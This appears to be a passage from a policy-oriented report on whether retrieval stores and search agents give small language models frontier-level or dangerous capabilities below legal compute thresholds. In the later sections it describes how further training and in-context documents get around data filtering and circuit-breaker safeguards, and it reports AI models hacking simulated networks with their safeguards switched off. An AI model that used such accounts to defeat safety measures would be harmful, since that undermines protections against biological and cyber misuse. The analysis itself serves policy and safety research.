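Most of the benefit came from small stores. In the median case, a store with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest improvement measured. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is 3 billion tokens, less text than Wikipedia contains.

An 8-billion-parameter model may need a store of more than 8 billion tokens. These stores were random samples of web text, and even a somewhat larger sample may still lack the page that answers a particular question. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA with different stores and found that the contents mattered a great deal. The model scored 55.4% with a widely used copy of Wikipedia and 69.0% with a newer copy that kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the pages that the question writers had used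 as sources raised the score to 85.2%.

Ning, Kong and colleagues (*Less LLM, More Documents*, 2025) studied why larger stores help. They divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on factual questions, adding one part at a time. A larger store made it more likely that a retrieved passage contained the answer, but the models' success in using such passages stayed about the same. Improvements became small after four to six parts.

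In this experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model with two parts of the store beat an 8-billion-parameter model with one. When both had all 12 parts, the larger model scored only slightly higher on Natural Questions, at 48.7 against 47.9. With a good store, increasing the parameter count beyond 4 billion improves performance on factual questions very little.

### Old text and new text

A retrieval store can supply information that a model never saw in training, or information that it saw but didn't retain. Singh and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing stores of new text with stores of text from the model's own training data. For models with 728 million parameters or more, stores of training text gave 72–92% of the benefit that stores of new text did. The advantage of new text was largest for models with little training and mostly disappeared with more training.

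This agrees with what Fang and colleagues found in much larger models, so a developer doesn't need a special archive to get most of the improvement on general tests. But both studies used broad web text and common benchmarks, so they don't show how much a model would gain from private or highly specialized documents. That gain could be much larger for questions whose answers appear nowhere in the training data.

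Singh and colleagues also estimated how many training tokens each token in the store could replace. Each stored token replaced less than one training token when the model had been trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter. Above that level it replaced several, because additional training was producing smaller and smaller gains. With more training, the store therefore becomes a more efficient substitute for further training, even though the total improvement it offers shrinks.

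### Likelihood and accuracy

Whether small or large models benefit more from retrieval depends on the measure. In the formula, smaller models mostly gain more in likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct answer. When Singh and colleagues fitted the formula to accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more on all six. On five of them, this reversed the pattern for likelihood.

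This happens because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.2%. A passage on the right topic might raise these to 1% and 2%. The right answer is now ten times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might start at 20% and 22% and move to 30% and 15% after the same passage, because it can identify which answer the passage supports. The right answer's probability has risen by only half, but the model now chooses it. Singh and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The reversal already appeared when they scored the probabilities of all the options relative to one another, before the model picked an answer.

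Singh and colleagues found that larger models gain more accuracy from retrieval, while the largest model tested by Fang and colleagues gained the least. These results may not conflict, because the studies cover different ranges of training compute. The largest training run by Singh and colleagues took about 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of the smallest run by Fang and colleagues. The benefit may rise while models are still learning to use retrieved passages and fall once they can answer most questions without them. Consistent with this, Ning and colleagues found that mid-sized models tended to gain the most from a larger store.

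A retrieval store is most valuable to a model that is already fairly good at reading, which is discouraging for someone who wants to build a very small model.

### Why recall and hard reasoning differ

A SimpleQA question usually has its answer written out on some page. The search has to find that page, and the model then has to copy out a name or a date. Models learn this kind of extraction early, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the store and very little on training compute. On such questions, a store can probably make up for even the difference in training compute between a small model and one at the American threshold, as the earlier result for the tiny Co-LMLM suggests.

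A GPQA question is different at both stages. The useful passage may explain a general principle in words that don't resemble the question, so a search based on similarity can miss it. If the search finds the passage, the model still has to apply the principle. Suppose a problem needs one obscure fact and four steps of reasoning, and a small model gets each step right 70% of the time. Even when the store supplies the fact, the model solves the problem only 24% of the time (0.7^4). With the same fact, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it 81% of the time.

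For the same reason, a strong model may get little from a store on hard problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse on all three GPQA subjects with CompactDS than without it, perhaps because its weights already contained the relevant facts and the extra passages interfered with its answers. QwQ 32B, which its developers trained specifically to reason, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on the hardest part of GPQA. So retrieval and reasoning can reinforce each other, especially if the model can search again as it works, but the store can't supply the reasoning.

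MMLU falls between the two extremes. Some of its questions test recall of facts and others require calculation or judgment, so its multiplier of 3 to 7 is an average over both kinds. A regulator who used a single multiplier for retrieval would therefore overestimate how much a store helps with hard reasoning and greatly underestimate how much it helps with recall.

### Extrapolating to the thresholds

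None of these experiments tested controlled amounts of training compute near a legal threshold. Fang and colleagues' largest run used about 1/14 of 10^25 FLOP, and Singh and colleagues' largest used about 1/7,400. The estimated scores for a model at the threshold come from extrapolating a curve fitted to five points.

That curve is also nearly flat in the relevant range. It gives 86.4% for a model at 10^25 FLOP and 90.4% for one at 10^26, compared with 81.9% for the largest model with retrieval. One more percentage point corresponds to about 35% more compute at 81.9%, and to more than 55% at 10^25 FLOP. Small errors in a score, or in the assumed ceiling of 94.07%, therefore become large errors in the multiplier. It is fairly safe to conclude that retrieval's multiplier on MMLU is below 14, because the largest model with retrieval would need about 4.5 more points to reach the curve's value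 at 10^25 FLOP. Whether the multiplier for a large model is 3 or 4 is much less certain.

The five models were also dense, whereas many current models are mixtures of experts, which already store facts with little training compute. Fang and colleagues note that their multipliers are similar to those for well-designed mixtures of experts, and leave open whether the two methods use the same information in the data. If they do, adding a store to a mixture of experts would help less than the multipliers suggest, and multiplying the two figures would count the same benefit twice.

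On the other hand, the models received one set of passages and had no special training in using them. Fang and colleagues think that when retrieval failed to help, the models had more often ignored the passages than been misled by them. Training might fix that, and the experiment with hand-picked passages suggests that better search would also help. The measured multipliers are best taken as estimates for simple retrieval with ordinary models, and a developer who designed a small model around its store could probably do better.

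## What small models with search tools achieve on hard tasks

In single-pass retrieval, a model receives one set of passages and then answers. A search agent is a model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. This helps most when answers are hard to find. On such questions, the best small agents of 2026 score within about 10 points of frontier models, with training compute that is probably less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. They trail by more on many long engineering and research tasks, where finding text is a smaller part of the work.

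### How a search agent works

Most search agents follow a loop called ReAct, which *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. The model writes down what it needs to find out, takes an action, and receives the result as new input. The paper's agent has two actions. "Search" sends a query and returns short extracts with their web addresses, and "browse" opens one of those pages and returns a summary of its content on a given point. The software that runs these actions and controls how much text they return is called a harness.

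One of their training questions concerns the restoration of the Apollo Belvedere, an ancient statue, which ended in October 2024. It asks what material Andrea Felice used to make the replica that replaced the statue's missing left hand. An agent might answer it like this:

1. **Plan.** The model lists what it knows (the statue, the date, the restorer and the hand) and notes that the answer must be a material.
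2. **Query.** It searches for the restoration and gets news reports about the statue's return to display.
3. **Read.** It opens the most detailed report, which mentions the new hand but not the material.
4. **Revise.** It searches for the restorer's name together with "left hand" and "cast," perhaps in Italian, because the statue is in the Vatican.
5. **Stop.** It finds a page that names the material, checks that the page is about the same hand and the same restorer, and answers.

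Single-pass retrieval would have ended at the second step. The later steps depend on the model identifying what is missing and working out another way to find it.

### Learning to search

Developers usually teach these skills by reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and showed it some examples of tool use. They then had it attempt each training question eight times. The algorithm compared the attempts and made the steps in the more successful ones more likely. Before each stage, the researchers removed questions that the model always or never got right, because it could learn nothing from them. They moved on to harder questions as the model improved. They also deleted the article behind each question from the training collection, so the model had to find the answer elsewhere.

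They built a local copy of about 32 million pages because searching the live web millions of times would have been slow and expensive. The agent made 73.2 million searches and page visits during training. If each involved 5,000 tokens of reading and writing, the total was about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, since running a token through the model and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter. Training the original model would have taken about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it used 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba has given for Qwen3. Learning to search would have added little more than 1% to that.

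The choice of training questions also affects accuracy. *ORBIT* (2026) compares three 4-billion-parameter agents that share a base model, a retriever and a training method but were trained on different questions. On average, they correctly answered 38.1%, 41.3% and 44.9% of questions about Wikipedia.

### Scores on search-heavy tests

A very small agent can answer most short factual questions. Dao and Vu (2025, *Jan-nano Technical Report*) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 83.2% on SimpleQA with search tools. Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice the size, scored 74.0% with single-pass retrieval.

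BrowseComp is much harder. OpenAI designed its questions so that the answers are difficult to find but easy to check, and an agent may need dozens of searches to answer one. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions, and agents often take it with a search engine and a tool for running code. The table compares small agents with a frontier model from around the same time. The compute figures all assume 36 trillion training tokens.

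| Small agent | Active parameters | Estimated training FLOP | BrowseComp | HLE with tools | Frontier model | BrowseComp | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 27.5% | 22.0% | GPT-5 | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.3 billion | 7.1 × 10^23 | 43.4% | 32.9% | GPT-5 | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 67.9% | 36.4% | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 52.1% |
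| Sage-A1.5 | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 81.7% | 55.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 64.5% |

The last three small agents are mixtures of experts with 30 to 35 billion total parameters. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) introduced the first. The MiroThinker line began a month later with *MiroThinker* (2025), whose largest model scored 47.1% on BrowseComp. By March 2026, the much smaller mini model in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) had scored 20 points higher. In October, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Sage-A1.5* (2026) reported scores close to GPT-5.4's on BrowseComp and slightly higher on HLE. Small agents were therefore about seven months behind the frontier on these two tests.

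Few developers publish the number of tokens they train on, so the compute estimates are rough. *Jais 3* (2026) gives figures for the open K2 Horizon models. One of them has 36 billion parameters, of which it uses 4.67 billion for each token, and trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates in the table are similar, and all are about 6–9% of the EU threshold and less than 1% of the American one.

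The comparison with frontier models is less exact than it looks in the table. Developers chose their own tools, and many of the frontier scores come from other companies' reports. On each BrowseComp question, Sage-A1.5 could make 300 tool calls per round for up to five rounds, starting from scratch each time, and a separate model summarized the pages it visited. An agent on the live web may also find the benchmark's answers, so the MiroThinker team blocked sites known to host them, including some pages on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. High percentages can also hide a large difference in reliability. For example, Sage-A1.5 failed almost twice as many BrowseComp questions as GPT-5.6 Sol.

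*Beyond Confidence* (2026) treats HLE as a test in which retrieval plays a minor role, because many of its questions need expert reasoning that documents don't supply.

### Help from larger models

Several of these agents learned from stronger models. MiroThinker-1.7-mini learned to imitate successful searches by strong language models, and a stronger model also guided which of two attempts it learned to prefer. Sage-A1.5 learned from other models' work in several fields, including long-document examples by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dao and Vu trained Jan-nano using only reinforcement learning, so it relied less on imitation, but they started from a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason.

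This kind of distillation adds little to a model's compute total. Sage-A1.5's examples of professional work contain several hundred million tokens. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 500 million tokens, generating them took about 10^20 FLOP. Even if the team had discarded 99 of every 100 attempts and a regulator counted every attempt, the total would be about 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.5% of the model's estimated training compute.

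### Small and frontier models with the same tools

Vuong, Pham and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *CORE*, giving three models the same harness and search index over fixed collections of documents. The models were GPT-5.4, Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.8-27B, a dense open model that Alibaba's Qwen team released on August 14, 2026. If Qwen3.8-27B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is eight times as much as Tongyi DeepResearch and more than half the EU threshold.

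| Test | Questions | Documents | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,000 | 94.9% | 87.1% | 80.1% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6 million | 51.3% | 34.1% | 28.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix, a large web collection | 57 | 553 million | 68.4% | 35.1% | 45.6% |

Both small models did well with a small collection. GPT-5.4's lead was much larger on the other two tests, but those tests use different questions, so the size of the collection may not be the only reason. The last test is also short, and Tongyi DeepResearch beat Qwen3.8-27B on it by only six questions.

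Much of GPT-5.4's advantage came from finding more of the evidence. On the Wikipedia test, it retrieved 58% of the relevant documents, compared with 39% for Qwen3.8-27B and 36% for Tongyi DeepResearch, even though all three used the same search index. It also made more searches, averaging 42 per question compared with 14 for Qwen3.8-27B. But Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 35 and retrieved less than Qwen3.8-27B, so the number of searches alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 probably wrote better queries as well.

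The experiment also shows why models should be compared using the same tools. With the harness from Tongyi DeepResearch's developers, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, not far above Tongyi DeepResearch's 80.1% with the better harness. The retriever can make an even bigger difference. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), a small Qwen agent answered 18.6% of 70 English questions with keyword search and 42.9% with a good embedder.

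### The same model with and without search

Vuong and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus with progressively better tools:

| Tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 4.6% |
| Repeated searches by vector similarity | 62.6% |
| Reranking and shorter extracts added | 70.8% |
| Options to reread sources and skip repeated text added | 80.1% |

The model could answer almost none of the questions from its weights alone, so nearly all of its score depended on the store. But some small models perform poorly as agents even with a store. In *CAFE* (2026), the older Qwen2.5-7B reached only 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The scoring was stricter, requiring exact matches to the reference answers, but this can't account for most of the difference.

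Training can also improve results when the tools stay the same. The Sage-A1.5 team trained a specialist search version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raising its BrowseComp score from 61.0% to 85.5%. A specialist science version raised the score on HLE with tools from 47.4% to 56.8%. Sage-A1.5, which combines several specialists, scored slightly lower than these two did on their own tests, with 81.7% on BrowseComp and 55.1% on HLE. A small model may have to give up some performance in each field to cover many, which again favors narrow specialists.

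Small models have also improved a great deal without retrieval. According to Qwen, Qwen3.8-27B scores 89.2% without lookup on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, reached only 34.8% on GPQA with retrieval. On HLE, Qwen3.8-27B scores 30.8% without tools, while Opus 4.6 scores 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them.

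### Software, mathematics and research

Frontier models keep a clearer lead on many tasks where the agent has to build or discover something. The following scores come from *Sage-A1.5*:

| Test | Task | Sage-A1.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in large software projects | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| SciCode | Writing scientific code | 44.3% | 56.1% |
| MLE-Bench-Lite | Winning medals in machine learning competitions | 65.2% | 77.3% |
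| CritPt | Physics research problems | 20.0% | 32.3% |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Writing research reports | 43.7% | 57.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks with several steps | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| FrontierScience-Research | Doctoral-level research subtasks | 48.3% | 26.7% |

Small models can now do well at ordinary software repair. Sage-A1.5 scored within four points of GPT-5.6 Sol with its network access switched off, so it couldn't have looked up a solution. Qwen3.8-27B trails Opus 4.6 by about five points at building a whole software project from a description (42.3% against 47.6%). The gap is wider on MLE-Bench-Lite, where an agent has up to 12 hours to explore data, train models and improve on its first attempt.

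Agents' Last Exam tests professional work in specialized software, and an agent passes a task only if everything it delivers is right. An early mistake can ruin the result, and a document that explains the software won't necessarily help the agent notice the mistake. Even GPT-5.6 Sol fails more than 70% of these tasks.

Sage-A1.5's lead on FrontierScience-Research is an exception to the pattern. Training on examples from a strong model raised its science specialist's score on this test from 2.5% to 70.0%, with access to search and code tools throughout. Such a large gain suggests that the original model couldn't use the tools or its existing knowledge well for this kind of work. The gain may be specific to problems that resemble the training examples, since the same specialist reached only 25.7% on CritPt.

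The evidence for mathematics is indirect, because it comes from large models and from formalizing known mathematics, which is different from finding new proofs. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives models 341 tasks in which they translate advanced textbook mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents can search Lean's mathematical library and test their code. With the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, Claude Opus 5 211, GPT-5.6 Sol 201 and Claude Opus 4.8 150. All four could search the same library, so the differences must come mostly from how they used it. Access to the library is therefore unlikely to bring a small model level with the best frontier models. GPT-6 Astra's lead also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer the strongest comparison for small agents.

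Writing a research report tests a kind of judgment, since the agent has to decide which sources matter and how they fit together. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, a grading system scored reports on 50 questions for quality and factual accuracy. The mini model almost matched ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research on quality (75.4 against 76.4) but trailed it on accuracy (78.4 against 85.5), although both used the web. All these tests set the question in advance, so they don't measure how well a model chooses a research problem or recognizes a promising result.

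### Models that recall well and reason poorly

An earlier kind of retrieval shows how a model can have the right information and still fail to reason with it. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbor language model. It stores a vector for each position in a body of text, together with the token that came next. When the model has to predict a token, software finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and notes which tokens followed them. It then mixes those suggestions with the model's own prediction:

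p(next token) = λ · p(neighbors) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the neighbors get. Using the neighbors improved text prediction considerably, and some researchers hoped that a model trained on poor or outdated text could do well with a better retrieval store.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested nearest-neighbor models on tasks ranging from judging the tone of a review to answering questions that combine several facts. The models did very well when patterns in the input were enough to give the answer, but they struggled when they had to combine pieces of information into something new. They still failed to find the correct answers when perfect retrieval was simulated, so better search could not have fixed the problem.

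The formula helps explain why. Suppose a user asks whether a novelist was alive when the telephone came into use. The store may hold both dates, but the neighbors only supply words that followed similar text, such as the "yes" or "no" after a question about another novelist. The retrieved text never enters the model's input, so the model can't compare the two dates.

Modern systems avoid this weakness by putting passages in the input, where every layer of the model can process them. Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher on exams when Lyu and colleagues hand-picked its passages than when ordinary search supplied them. Geng and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against one design, not against retrieval in general. An agent still has to reason about the text it finds, and the gaps on CritPt and SciCode are consistent with small models being worse at that.

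### What a single vector can't represent

A second weakness is in the search, which usually relies on a single vector for each passage. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that the number of dimensions in these vectors limits which combinations of documents a query can return.

In the simplest case, with one dimension, each document is a number on a line, say A, B and C in that order, and its score is that number multiplied by the query's. A positive query ranks the documents from one end of the line and a negative query ranks them from the other. The top two can be A and B, or B and C, but never A and C, even when answering a question requires both.

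Adding dimensions removes this obstacle but not others. The general proof uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, marked +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. To retrieve the right documents for every query, the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the sign rank minus one. The researchers expect retrieval to be especially hard when many queries share documents in different combinations, though they couldn't prove which pattern is the hardest.

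The researchers turned this into a test called LIMIT, which uses short descriptions of what people like and simple questions about who likes a given thing. Even on the small version, which has only 46 documents, embedders with up to 4,096 dimensions had trouble, and scores were lower with fewer dimensions. Training an embedder on similar examples barely helped, which suggests that the problem wasn't unfamiliar text.

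Search agents can work around this limit. The proof concerns what one query can return, but an agent can find A with one query and C with another, then combine them. It can also follow a name or a link from one document to the next. BrowseComp questions often require this, and agents now answer most of them.

A harness can also use richer comparisons. Vuong and colleagues first retrieve 300 passages with single vectors, then rerank them with a method called late interaction, which keeps a separate vector for each token. For every token in the query, it finds the best match in the passage, then adds up those matches:

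score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the vector for a token in the query and vⱼ is the vector for a token in the passage. Different parts of the query can then match different parts of the passage, so one vector doesn't have to represent the whole passage. This matching method and shorter extracts together raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 62.6% to 70.8%.

These methods only partly overcome the limits of single-vector search. The reranker only reorders the 300 passages that the first stage finds, so the agent misses any relevant passage outside that set unless a different query retrieves it.

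## Whether retrieval gives small models dangerous capabilities

Compute thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. California's law addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A retrieval store undermines such a law only if small models are safe mainly because they lack facts. A store can easily supply missing facts, but making a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network seems to depend more on practical skill and sustained reasoning, which a store supplies poorly.

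### Supplying knowledge that training left out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest direct test of whether retrieval gives small models dangerous capabilities, although its main purpose was to make openly released models safer by keeping hazardous biology text out of their training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them, and a little further training usually undoes safeguards that the developer added late. A model that never learned the material might be harder to misuse.

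The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a specialized vocabulary list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to put some harmless documents back.

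The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge or reading ability.

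O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted relearning it for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack was modest, using about 1/1,800 of the compute of the original training, and the researchers acknowledge that someone able to run it could probably run a longer one. They think high-quality hazardous text would be harder to obtain than the compute.

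Putting the information in the input worked at once. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, aiming for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the input, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered one did. Reading a 300-token abstract takes a model of this size about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, three million times less than the further training. (The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

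Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no model withstood further training combined with an abstract, and anyone who has the weights can use both.

The researchers removed one body of knowledge from a small model, left the rest of its training nearly unchanged, and then supplied that knowledge through the input. A developer who kept a model small and moved its facts to a store would do the same. Most retrieval experiments instead add a store to a model that already knows much of what the store contains. The result of this experiment strongly supports the premise that a small model can use facts it never learned.

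This result is much weaker evidence that such a system is dangerous. The researchers gave the model the abstract that contained the answer, so it didn't have to search and hardly had to reason. A non-expert could have answered the same questions by reading the abstract.

### Harms that need little compute

Small models can already be used to cause some harms. In the position paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues that governments have concentrated on large models and neglected those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri looked at disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes.

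Puri based the scale of each type of attack on real campaigns, such as the automated posting around the Brexit referendum. Puri then broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the compute needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. Puri also ran simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, such as post length and model size. Nearly all the campaigns were feasible on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would provide more compute than even the upper estimates required.

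The Brexit campaign had 50,000 to 100,000 posts. If a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each, it would use about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute needed to embed the trillion-token store in the earlier example. Puri also found that ordinary business and academic computing, such as predicting protein structures, uses more compute than any of these campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate work.

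Puri measured the cost of producing the material but didn't test whether it would deceive anyone. Puri cites other experiments on that question, including one in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was about as politically persuasive as many larger models, but acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. The influence of the historical campaigns is also uncertain.

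The bigger limitation of Puri's study, for compute thresholds, is the kind of harm it covers. Business email scams cost $2.9 billion in 2023, according to FBI figures that Puri cites, but that is the total for many separate crimes, and California's definition applies to a single incident. These campaigns also depend more on fluent text and convincing imitation than on rare facts. A search tool might help a fraudster personalize an email, but it wouldn't make much difference to a cloned voice or a flood of political posts. The study is good evidence that small models below the thresholds can do harm, but very little of that harm comes from retrieval.

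### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Missing knowledge has seemed to matter most for biological weapons. Much of what a laboratory scientist knows is tacit knowledge, or practical know-how such as how healthy cells look or why a procedure that worked last week has failed today. People seldom write this knowledge down, so a retrieval store will usually lack it.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and elsewhere built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure some of this know-how with questions about troubleshooting experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the test's original study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

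Openly available models now do this too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models on SecureBio's tests, all without tools. The models wrote free-form answers on World-Class Biology. On the other tests, they had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get a question right.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
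|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3%. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token. OpenAI says training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold.

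On these tests, a model below the threshold can beat the expert reference without looking anything up. Zhang and colleagues report that experts taking such tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. If search were enough to answer the questions, the experts should have done much better. Training seems to let a model combine scattered hints about what goes wrong in laboratories, and a single search is unlikely to reproduce that. For the questions that matter most here, a retrieval store may therefore be a poor substitute for training.

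Reflection cautions that the tests don't show whether a model would improve anyone's laboratory work. Two trials have examined how much models help untrained people.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Only 57 novices took part, and they knew which condition they were in, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

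A trial in a real laboratory gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use frontier models with some safeguards switched off. The novices worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

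In the group with models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Some results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly short of statistical significance) and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

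Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone do a procedure can evidently teach things that written instructions don't, and those videos were already free. The models also made factual mistakes, often recommending the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Better retrieval could plausibly reduce such errors, so the trial doesn't show that lookup is useless for laboratory work.

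Both trials used frontier models that are now about 18 months old. Small agents have since overtaken some models of that period on search-heavy tests, so the trials may give a rough idea of how much a small model with a retrieval store could help a novice today. If so, it would help a great deal with written problems and perhaps a little with laboratory work. The laboratory benefit could grow with models that interpret video well or guide a user through each step.

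### Breaking into simulated networks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so they don't require hands-on tacit knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

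AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models had their safeguards switched off. They also faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so attacking a company with a good security team would be harder.

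A retrieval store would probably not have been enough for a small model to do the same. The store could include information on known weaknesses and how common software works, but AISI hadn't planted a route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find one. Constantin writes that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Sage-A1.5, the strongest small agent in the earlier comparisons, trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on most long tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

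The next generation of models also improved greatly on other cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category. A small agent that searches the web nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be far behind the frontier in hacking.

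Models that anyone can download are catching up, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The range results come from fewer tests, so AISI treats them as weaker evidence.

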